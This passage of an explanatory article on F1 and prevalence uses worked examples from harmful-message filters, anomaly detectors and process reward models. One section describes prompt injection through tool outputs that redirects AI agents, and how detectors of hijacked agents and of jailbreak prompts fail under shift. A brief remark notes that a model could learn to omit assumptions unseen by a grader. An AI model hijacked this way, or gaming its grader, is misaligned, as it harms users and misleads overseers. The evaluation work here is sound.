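Lyu describes picking the best run as widespread but doesn't measure how common it is. The finding about detectors that output random noise matters because the same luck raises the scores of detectors with some skill. Suppose the company trains its filter ten times from different random starting points, and the F1 scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will be about 0.815 on average. The company can avoid this inflation by reporting the mean, or by choosing one of the ten on validation data and testing only that one.

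### F1 in cross-validation

A company with few labelled messages may not be able to set aside separate validation and test sets. Cross-validation makes better use of the messages it has. The company splits them into parts called folds, trains the filter on all the folds but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until it has tested the filter on every fold. Each time, it has to choose the threshold using only the training folds. If it waits until the end and picks the threshold that works best on the test folds, it is reporting best F1 again.

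There is then more than one way to combine the results. Suppose there are ten harmful messages, two in each of five folds:

| Fold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

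The same filter decisions give different F1 scores depending on how the folds are combined. Pooling the counts gives 0.63, and averaging the five F1 scores gives 0.57. Averaging precision and recall separately and then combining them gives 0.60 if the undefined precision counts as 0, and 0.67 if the software leaves it out. Some programs might drop fold 5, which would raise the average F1 to 0.71.

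Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compared these methods experimentally and recommended pooling the counts. The other methods gave biased results, especially when positive cases were rare. Averaging F1 over small folds tends to underestimate it, because each extra true positive raises F1 by less than the one before. Suppose two folds contain two harmful messages each, and the model catches both in one fold and neither in the other, with no false alarms. The average F1 is 0.50, but the pooled F1 is 0.67.

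## What happens when the mix of cases changes

One in ten messages in the company's test set is harmful. On the live service the share could be closer to one in a hundred, since most people never send harmful messages and the testers went looking for them. Filter A's precision and F1 would then be much lower than in the test, even if it still caught the same share of harmful messages and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones.

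### The same filter at different prevalences

Suppose a share b of N messages is harmful. The filter catches recall × b × N harmful messages and blocks false positive rate × (1 − b) × N harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the earlier formula for precision, because N cancels out:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

F1 is twice the number caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number that are harmful:

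F1 = (2 × recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b) + b)

At its usual threshold of 0.5, filter A has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2.2%. For 10,000 messages, that gives:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 111 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 80 | 220 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
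| 0.1% | 8 | 222 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The filter is the same in every row. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, it blocks slightly more harmless messages, but there are only a tenth as many harmful ones to catch.

Odds give the same result. A flag from filter A multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 36, which is the filter's recall divided by its false positive rate. At 10% prevalence, the odds are 1 to 9 before the flag and 4 to 1 after it. At 1%, they are 1 to 99 before and about 1 to 3 after, so most flagged messages are harmless.

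*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two groups of patients. Sick people's scores from a classifier have the same distribution in both groups, and so do healthy people's. The classifier's F1 is 79.1% in the group where half the people are sick and 55.7% in the group where 5% are. Both figures are consistent with a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 4%.

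Many other measures also depend on prevalence. According to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), accuracy, precision and Cohen's kappa change with prevalence when recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, but the mean of the recalls for the two classes does not. Macro F1 also changes, and for Filter A it falls from 0.89 at 10% prevalence to 0.69 at 1%.

It therefore makes no sense to compare F1 scores directly when they come from test sets with different prevalence. Even a comparison on a single test set may not hold in use. These are filter A's F1 scores at its three thresholds:

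| Prevalence | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A different threshold gives the highest F1 in each row. Filter C at 0.5 had the same counts as A at 0.8, so at their default thresholds C has a lower F1 than A when 10% of messages are harmful (0.73 against 0.80) but a higher one when 1% are (0.56 against 0.40).

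### Raising F1 by changing the test set

Many anomaly detectors train only on normal cases. Any anomalies in the training part of the data are then left over, and researchers often move them into the test set to avoid wasting them. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed how much this can raise F1. They ran one standard detector on three public datasets and changed only the way they evaluated it:

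| Test set and threshold | Arrhythmia | KDD Cup | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all cases, threshold from the training data | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20% of normal cases and every anomaly, threshold from the test set | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 5% of normal cases and every anomaly, threshold from the test set | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| The same cases, threshold with the best F1 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

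AUROC changed by no more than 0.01 on any dataset. Part of the jump between the first two rows comes from the new threshold rule. The second and third rows use the same rule and differ only in the number of normal cases.

The higher scores are less impressive than they look. In the Arrhythmia test set, the share of anomalies rises from about 46% in the second row to 77% in the third. At 77%, a program that flags every case gets an F1 of 0.87, the same as the detector.

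The choice of procedure also changes which dataset looks hardest. By F1, KDD Cup is the hardest of the three in the first row and the easiest in the second. Fourure and colleagues found that published papers often left their procedure unclear and some compared scores from different procedures. They recommend keeping the extra anomalies, which make the results more precise, but reporting AUROC instead of F1.

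### Reweighting to a reference prevalence

F1 can still be useful if everyone calculates it for the same prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula for this. It gives every false positive a weight

w = b(1 − r) / (r(1 − b))

where b is the prevalence in the test set and r is the reference prevalence. The reweighted score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

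To convert filter A's result from 10% prevalence to 1%, the company would weight each false positive by w = (0.10 × 0.99)/(0.01 × 0.90) = 11. The filter's 200 false positives then count as 2,200, and F1 is 1,600/(1,600 + 2,200 + 200), or 0.40, as in the earlier table. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which evaluates methods for controlling what language models write, adjusts F1 to a fixed prevalence in this way.

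Another method is to delete cases at random until the test set has the desired mix. One round of deletion may remove mostly easy cases or mostly hard ones, so researchers repeat the process and average the results. Siblini and colleagues did this 1,000 times on credit card data, and the average AUPRC was very close to the one from their formula. The formula is quicker and uses every case.

The reference prevalence should be close to the prevalence expected in use. Siblini and colleagues tried a reference prevalence of 50% on four datasets where fewer than 1% of cases were positive. This made each false positive count less than a hundredth as much as before. The reweighted measures then ranked models more like AUROC did than like the original measures did.

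Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty about the false positive rate. For filter A, 200 false positives among 9,000 harmless messages give a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 2.5% for that rate, so its F1 at 1% prevalence is probably between 0.37 and 0.43. If the company had tested only 100 harmless messages and the filter had blocked two of them, F1 could plausibly be from 0.18 to 0.67. A test set with few harmless messages provides little information about how the filter will perform where nearly all messages are harmless.

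Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this problem with real data. Their detector searched the prices of stock-index futures for sudden moves after economic announcements, and they checked what it found against official release dates. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the US Federal Reserve | 100% | 1.00 |
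| First Friday of each month | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 0.18 |

The detector's measured precision on the third set is 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the precision formula predicts. Someone who tested the detector on the first two sets might expect about 0.955. The detector accepts about 36% of dates with no announcement, but testing on the Federal Reserve meetings could not show this because every meeting had an announcement.

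The formula did so well partly because Huang and colleagues used the detector's actual recall on each set. Recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve meetings but only about 66% on the business days. With the 90% figure, the formula would have predicted a precision of 0.23 for the business days. That is still a far better estimate than 0.955, but recall can't always be carried over from one set to another.

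### Changes in the mix of categories

Overall recall can change even when prevalence and the recall for each kind of harm stay the same. It is an average of those recalls, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall recall = sum of (share of harmful messages × recall) over all kinds

Filter A catches 90% of harassment, 80% of fraud, and 40% of both self-harm and weapons messages. Filter B catches 80% of each. With 1,000 harmful messages and 200 false positives, they compare as follows:

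| Harassment / fraud / self-harm / weapons | Recall of A | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 250 / 100 / 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 850 / 100 / 30 / 20 | 0.865 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 300 / 250 / 300 / 150 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A and B tied because of the mix of cases in the test set. A has the higher F1 on a service with mostly harassment, and B has a much higher F1 on one with many self-harm and weapons messages.

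A change in the mix can also hide an improvement. Suppose engineers raise A's recall by two percentage points for every kind of harm, while the mix shifts from the first row of the table to the last. Overall recall falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and a manager who sees only that number will think the update failed.

The company can correct for this by putting the share of each category it expects in use into the formula. If it doesn't know the shares, it can at least try several plausible mixes. But it has only 50 weapons messages, so a mix that gives them a large weight makes the result less certain.

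The same thing happens when some sources contribute more data than others. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five patients, one of whom supplied far more images than the others. The program did well on that patient's images, so the average over all images was high, but its average scores for the other four patients were much lower.

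F1 also depends on the mix of harmless messages. Filter A blocks 20% of harmless messages about the sender's own distress and 1.6% of other harmless messages. The test set has 300 messages about distress among its 9,000 harmless ones, but on a mental health forum there might be 1,800. The filter would then block 476 harmless messages instead of 200, and F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 with no change in prevalence.

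### Rare attacks on AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks using tools such as email, payment services and web browsers. An attacker can redirect an agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Researchers have built detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag sessions where this has happened.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) covers eleven evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. This was not a systematic review, so there may be exceptions. Successful attacks are probably a small share of sessions on a real service. If so, an F1 score from a test set where half the sessions are attacks is a poor guide to how well a detector would perform there.

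They tested several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a benchmark of artificial sessions, with thresholds meant to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, they got these results:

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.795 | 28.4% | 0.054 |
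| Behaviour and which tools the agent called | 0.879 | 0.771 | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Behaviour and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| All the words in the record | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0% | at least 0.77 |

The second detector has an AUROC of 0.879. Half of the test sessions were attacks, so its precision on the test set works out to 0.80 and its F1 to 0.79. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would fall to 0.076 and its F1 to 0.14. An analyst would have to go through about 12 false alarms for every real attack the detector flagged.

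That precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if none of the harmless sessions were hard negatives and 0.039 if all of them were, a threefold difference that is large enough to change how many analysts a company needs.

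The last detector in the table scored high mostly because it had learned how each type of session in the benchmark was generated. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, its AUROC was 0.520, close to random guessing.

### When the scores themselves change

The corrections above all assume that the model still scores each kind of case as it did in the test. If harmful messages become rarer but are otherwise unchanged, the filter gives them the same range of scores as before. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, so the company can calculate the new F1. But if people start using slang that the filter has never seen, harmful messages get lower scores and recall falls. The company can't calculate the new recall from the old test results, so it has to label new messages.

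Abbasi and colleagues show how large such a change can be. They hid a growing share of the tool names from their detectors at test time, to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools. With all the names visible, the detector that reads the order of the calls had the highest AUROC (0.936), followed by the one that reads tools and behaviour (0.879) and the one that reads behaviour alone (0.830). With every name hidden, the ranking reversed, and the same detectors scored 0.674, 0.787 and 0.830 respectively. The ranking changed when roughly half of the calls used unfamiliar tools.

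The thresholds also failed to limit false positives. The false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% for the detector that reads the order of the calls, and from 19.2% to 65.7% for the one that reads tools and behaviour. Unfamiliar tools were given either a special input or no input at all, and neither detector had been trained on such cases. When Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names at random during training, the false positive rate of the detector that reads the order of the calls stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, and its AUROC with every name hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794.

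Another detector converts each step into a numerical summary of its text, so it can handle new tool names without special treatment, but it still did worse on an unfamiliar area of work. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four areas and tested it on a fifth, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in some areas, and its recall fell to 34.5% in banking.

AgentDrift is an extreme case, because its areas of work share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the detector that reads tools and behaviour and the one that reads behaviour alone. But none of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, so reweighting their results to another prevalence would have been pointless.

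AlignmentCheck, a detector that needs no training on either benchmark, uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught about the same share of attacks on both benchmarks, 87% on AgentDrift and 88% on AgentDojo. But it flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions on AgentDrift and only 3.8% on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.054 on AgentDrift and 0.32 on AgentDojo.

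### Whether a false-alarm budget carries over

A threshold set by a limit on the false positive rate, or false-alarm budget, still depends on the harmless messages used to set it, even though it looks safer than a threshold tuned for F1 because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with five detectors of prompts that try to get around a language model's safety rules. They set each threshold on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, allowing false alarms on up to 5% of them. They then measured false alarms on harmless prompts written by real users, with four language models.

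On one collection of users' prompts, a detector called MTK had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model, against a limit of 5%. On a second collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded that limit. If filter A's false positive rate rose by the same factor as MTK's in the worst case, from 2.2% to 12%, its F1 at 10% prevalence would fall from 0.80 to 0.56.

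Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could plausibly push the false-alarm rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were above that. MTK gave the curated prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold that suited the curated ones was too low for real users' prompts. The small sample wasn't the main cause of MTK's false alarms, because thresholds set on an equally small sample of real users' prompts produced fewer of them.

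Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. Thresholds set on one collection of users' prompts also worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly, though not perfectly. A company is therefore better off setting its threshold on a sample of its own traffic than on a tidy public dataset.

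### Telling the two kinds of change apart

A falling score alone does not show whether the model has got worse or the cases it is meant to catch have become rarer. Siblini and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector whose AUPRC fell over time while fraud was also becoming rarer, so the detector might have been working as well as ever. Filter A's F1 could likewise drop to 0.40 because prevalence has fallen to 1%, or because the filter, at 10% prevalence, caught only 400 of 1,000 harmful messages and blocked 600 harmless ones.

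The share of messages that the filter flags is a useful clue because the company can measure it without labelling anything. At 1% prevalence, filter A should flag about 3.0% of messages. If it flags 5% instead, prevalence may have risen to 3.6%, or the false positive rate to 4.2%.

For a quick estimate of precision on new data, Opitz suggests multiplying recall by the expected prevalence and dividing by the share flagged. Here that gives 0.80 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.16. The estimate is right if prevalence is still 1% and recall is still 0.80, but if prevalence has risen to 3.6%, the true precision is 0.57. The company could read 200 flagged messages to see which explanation fits better, since about 32 would be harmful at 1% prevalence and about 114 at 3.6%.

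A fall in recall is harder to notice because the missed messages are scattered among thousands of harmless ones. At 1% prevalence and a recall of 0.80, about one in 485 of the messages that pass is harmful. If recall dropped to 0.40, the rate would be only about one in 160, so readers would have to check several thousand messages to be reasonably sure that recall had fallen.

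## A full example: models that grade steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores steps of reasoning in roughly the way the company's filter scores messages. It takes a problem and a language model's written solution, and estimates how likely each step is to be right. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers, to abandon a line of reasoning that has gone wrong, or to reward good steps in training. A general language model can do the same job if prompted to check the solution step by step.

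The kind of error matters because a process reward model may detect bad arithmetic but not a missing assumption. A language model trained on its scores could then leave out assumptions without lowering those scores.

The threshold matters whenever scores have to be turned into decisions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the first step whose score, after a penalty for uncertainty, falls below a set level. It then discards the solution from that step on and has the language model write a new ending.

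The right threshold also depends on what the scores mean. Li and colleagues explain that developers often have a language model continue the solution from a step many times (16 in their data) and count how often it reaches the right answer, rather than asking people whether the step is correct. A score of 0.5 means about half of the continuations succeed. On an olympiad problem, a correct step might lead to the right answer only one time in five, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

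### Planted errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a test of process reward models with 6,216 solutions to maths problems and 83,456 labelled steps. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K, a public collection with steps labelled by people, to introduce one of eight kinds of error. On average, a solution has about 13 steps, and about two of them are wrong. A ninth category has 165 correct solutions by another language model, to test whether reward models accept different ways of reaching an answer.

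Because the errors are planted, nobody has to sort them into categories afterwards. But each of the eight categories has about 757 solutions, regardless of how often language models make that kind of mistake. The categories also overlap, since Song and colleagues define two of them, confident errors and rules from the wrong domain, as special cases of a third.

Five volunteers checked 10% of the solutions and found the changes correct and reasonable in over 92% of them. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 solutions could contain a change that is incorrect or unreasonable. The labels on individual steps can also be doubtful. In an example on the project's code page, PRMBench (2025), the problem involves the price of a pencil. GPT-4o's version of the solution assumes the answer, 29 cents, and then checks it against the problem's two equations. The labels mark three of these steps as errors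 but not the fourth, which finishes the same check.

An example in the paper is more worrying. The problem is to find a product of four terms containing cosines, and GPT-4o's version of the solution takes a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines. Song and colleagues mark eight steps as wrong, but only two contain false mathematics. In the first of the other six, GPT-4o only proposes the detour. In the next three it states the formula and applies it correctly, in another it correctly notes that the detour doesn't help, and in the last it gives the right answer without deriving it. GPT-4o matched the labels on 15 of the 16 steps in this solution, more than the other three models shown. It may have an advantage on this test because it wrote the errors.

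### Scores by category

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest overall score of the process reward models in the paper. These are its results:

| Category | What is wrong | Score | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A step adds nothing | 50.4 | 5.4% |
| Circular logic | The solution assumes what it should derive | 58.8 | 22.8% |
| Factual error | A step contradicts something established | 73.7 | 50.6% |
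| Contradiction | Two steps conflict | 71.1 | 54.5% |
| Wrong domain | A rule holds elsewhere but not here | 72.2 | 58.7% |
| Confident error | A false claim made with unwarranted certainty | 78.6 | 64.1% |
| Missing condition | The solution leaves out something it needs | 60.3 | 24.1% |
| Deception | A statement looks right but is subtly altered | 71.2 | 44.3% |
| No errors | Nothing | 99.4 | none to catch |
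| All | | 68.2 | 38.7% |

The model can barely detect redundant steps. It scores about 50 in that category, while a model that accepted every step would score about 46. But redundant steps are not false. In one example, the solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and then repeats the division to confirm the result. The repeat counts as an error, though many teachers would approve of it.

Training may explain part of this. Steps in PRM800K are labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, and Song and colleagues say that the neutral ones are often redundant. Developers who train on this data have to choose how to treat neutral steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted them as correct when training their own model, which teaches a model to accept redundancy. That might not matter to a developer who only wants right answers, but it probably would matter to one who pays for every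 word the language model writes.

The score of 99.4 in the last category can't come from the same formula as the others. The formula averages an F1 for correct steps and an F1 for wrong steps, and a model can't earn any score on the second when the solutions contain no wrong steps. Song and colleagues don't explain how they scored this category. If 99.4 is the F1 for correct steps alone, the model accepted 98.8% of them. If it is accuracy, the model accepted 99.4%.

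This affects the broader groups into which the paper sorts its categories. The model averages 77.0 on "sensitivity", the last three categories, and 73.9 on "soundness", the four from factual errors to confident errors, so sensitivity looks easier. Without the error-free category, the model's sensitivity average falls to 65.8, and soundness looks easier.

### What goes into the overall score

The overall score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum:

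PRMScore = w₁ × F1 for wrong steps + w₂ × F1 for correct steps

Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to maximise the differences between models, but they don't give the values with the formula. Their results show that both weights are one half. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an F1 of 45.1 for wrong steps and 91.4 for correct ones, and its PRMScore of 68.2 is the mean of the two. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a similar test for medical reasoning, writes the formula with equal weights and attributes it to PRMBench. PRMScore is therefore an ordinary macro F1 with two classes.

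ReasonEval-7B shows how such an average can hide a weakness. It accepts 95.5% of correct steps and catches 21.2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps with the benchmark's usual mix, that gives:

| | Wrong steps (157) | Correct steps (843) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 38 |
| Accepted | 124 | 805 |

The F1 is 66/228, or 0.29, for wrong steps and 1,610/1,772, or 0.91, for correct steps. Their mean is 0.60, which is a PRMScore of 60. The F1 for correct steps is high almost entirely because correct steps are common. A model that accepted every step would also get 0.91 for correct steps, but 0 for wrong steps, giving it a PRMScore of about 46.

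Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, list results for further models on the same test. Together with those from Song and colleagues, they show how many different profiles produce a middling score:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 60.5 |
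| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |

The two ReasonEval models have nearly the same score, but the larger one catches more than twice as many wrong steps. GenPRM-7B catches the most wrong steps but has the lowest score, because it rejects almost half of the correct ones. *MedPRMBench* found the same pattern in a medical model, which caught 83.8% of wrong steps but scored 56.1.

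Agrawal and colleagues conclude that these models consistently accept too many steps, though GenPRM-7B is an exception in their table. They attribute this to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. They call a wrong step that a model accepts a "false positive", because correct steps are usually the positive class in papers on process reward models. For the company's filter, the equivalent mistake would be a false negative.

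Song and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50.0 and describe even the top score of 68.8 as only marginally better. Their table lists the random guesser's accuracy as 50% on both correct and wrong steps, but by their formula, a guesser with that accuracy would score about 43. Random guessing can reach 50 only by flagging about 16% of steps, the same share that are wrong.

The models in these tables are old. The two that tied for the top score, o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, date from 2024. But *GPRM* (2026) shows that researchers were still using both PRMBench and ProcessBench in November 2026. Agrawal and colleagues trained a newer model, PRISM, which accepts 47.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, compared with 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

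PRISM was trained on pairs of steps from PRM800K, and PRMBench consists mostly of altered PRM800K solutions, so some of that gain may come from the overlap between the training and test material. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) avoids this problem by excluding every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

### Two scores for one model

To turn each model's scores into verdicts, Song and colleagues used its "specified threshold", but they don't say what the thresholds were. This matters most for Skywork-PRM-7B, which has two very different results in the same paper:

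| PRMScore | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| 36.2 | 30.1% | 79.7% |
| 65.1 | 88.5% | 42.7% |

The first score ranks it second from last among 11 process reward models, and the second ranks it fourth among 14. Lowering the threshold for accepting a step would have this effect, and so might a change in how the software reads the model's output. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The official PRMBench leaderboard lists only the score of 36.2.

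The results by category suggest that the paper mixes two runs. Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 87% to 89% of correct steps for redundancy, contradictions, wrong domains and confident errors, but only 25% to 31% for the other four kinds of error. The overall figure of 88.5% is impossible if all eight category figures are right, so the four low ones are probably left over from the earlier run. The smaller Skywork-PRM-1.5B has the same split.

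Skywork-PRM-7B may be about equally good at spotting contradictions and factual errors, even though it scored 67.1 on contradictions and 36.7 on factual errors. Scores for different categories are comparable only if the threshold and everything else about the run stayed the same.

### The F1 in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models on naturally occurring errors. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems from four datasets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts out of at most five agreed. They dropped about 30% of solutions, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

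They didn't ask the experts to label types of error, because they considered this intractable. They also ignored every step after the first mistake. If a solution gets x = 2 where it should have x = 3, later steps may follow correctly from the wrong value, and it is unclear whether to call them wrong.

A model passes on a flawed solution only if it names the right step, and on a flawless one only if it accepts every step. The benchmark's "F1" is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

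F1 = 2 × accuracy on flawed × accuracy on flawless / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on flawless)

ProcessBench's F1 can differ widely from the F1 of precision and recall. If a model finds the right step in 40% of flawed solutions, flags a wrong place in another 20%, and accepts 90% of flawless solutions, its ProcessBench F1 is 0.55. On Omni-MATH, one of the four datasets, with 759 flawed solutions and 241 flawless ones, its ordinary F1 for detecting flawed solutions would be 0.74.

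The ProcessBench version of F1 doesn't depend on the share of flawed solutions, which is 52% for GSM8K and 76% for Omni-MATH. It also gives a score of 0 to a model that accepts everything, while the same model would score about 46 on PRMBench. Its main drawback is that it is called F1, which usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Most of the process reward models in the study gave yes-or-no predictions, but the two Skywork models gave scores that needed a threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose the one with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it for all four datasets. Here is the larger Skywork model next to one that needed no tuning and the one they trained themselves:

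| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The Skywork model's 70.8 on GSM8K is its highest F1 at any threshold, because Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold using the test labels. That score makes up a quarter of the model's average, and GSM8K is the only one of the four subsets where the Skywork model beats the one they trained. The inflation is probably small, since they tuned a single threshold on 400 solutions. A bigger concern is that a threshold suited to school arithmetic may be wrong for olympiad problems, where even good steps can get low scores.

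Zheng and colleagues conclude that existing process reward models typically fail on harder problems. The threshold could account for some of the Skywork model's fall from 70.8 to 21.0. But the RLHFlow model, whose threshold they didn't tune, lost a similar proportion of its score, so the conclusion probably holds in general.

Later papers have handled the threshold in different ways. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the same procedure for every model it tests, but also chooses between methods of turning scores into verdicts. For example, one method uses the raw change in score from one step to the next, while another uses the change after mapping the scores to a range from 0 to 1. The paper picks the combination of method and threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K, then includes GSM8K in the average. Each extra option makes it more likely that the result is higher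 by chance.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for its own model and reports the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. It also reports a very low F1 for a model trained on automatic labels and attributes this to the labels. If the researchers used 0.5 for that model too, a badly placed threshold might partly explain the low F1, as it did for filter C.

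*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports separate accuracies for flawed and flawless solutions beside each F1 score, so readers can see whether a model is too strict or too lenient, which F1 alone doesn't show. The study's new model beat a language model prompted as a judge by 8 to 14 points of F1, and its accuracy on flawed solutions rose by up to 15 points, with the largest gain on Omni-MATH. Tuning on validation solutions from all four datasets would be fairer.

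### Whether the scores predict usefulness

Song and colleagues also checked whether process reward models with a higher PRMScore picked right answers more often in practice. A language model wrote eight answers to each problem. The reward model multiplied the scores of the steps in each answer and picked the answer with the highest product.

Their measure, Somers' D, is roughly the share of pairs of models that the two results rank the same way, minus the share they rank oppositely. It was −0.05 for seven selected models, which is practically no relationship, and 0.28 for all 13. The 13 models picked answers with similar accuracy, between 82.6% and 84.4%, so there was little difference for PRMScore to predict.

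The figure of 0.28 also depends on the two Skywork models, which were among the better ones at picking answers. It was calculated with their higher PRMScores, 61.1 and 65.1. With the lower scores given elsewhere in the paper, 31.7 and 36.2, it would be about −0.15. The models would pick the same answers in both cases, because multiplying step scores involves no threshold.

Song and colleagues take the weak relationship as a sign that picking answers is a poor test of a process reward model. A language model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a test that checks only the answer counts that solution as correct. Zheng and colleagues found that this is common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

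If this explanation is right, PRMScore should predict success best where right answers nearly always come from right reasoning. The results fit this prediction, with a Somers' D of 0.50 on GSM8K, 0.26 on MATH and 0.22 on OlympiadBench. But the evidence is weak, because the models' accuracies on GSM8K differed by at most 1.3 points.

The other possibility is that PRMBench measures the wrong things for picking answers. A redundant step doesn't make an answer wrong, so ignoring redundancy doesn't make a model worse at picking. The model also only has to rank the right answer above the others, whereas PRMScore measures verdicts at a threshold. Experiments by Li and colleagues give this explanation some support. Their new training method and selection rule raised accuracy at picking from 16 answers by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the underlying model, while they say only that the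 ability to detect wrong steps was preserved.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that one kind of mistake matters more than the other. They consider a model that accepts or rejects whole answers. If a share p of the answers is right and the model accepts every right answer and a share a of the wrong ones, then with a large supply of answers the chance of picking a right one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

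With p = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the limit is 0.83, and generating more answers won't raise it. Agrawal and colleagues say that rejecting right answers only slows the search down, but they prove this for a model that never accepts a wrong answer. The formula is the model's precision. If the model in the example also rejected half of the right answers, the limit would fall to 0.71, so a developer can't ignore either kind of mistake.

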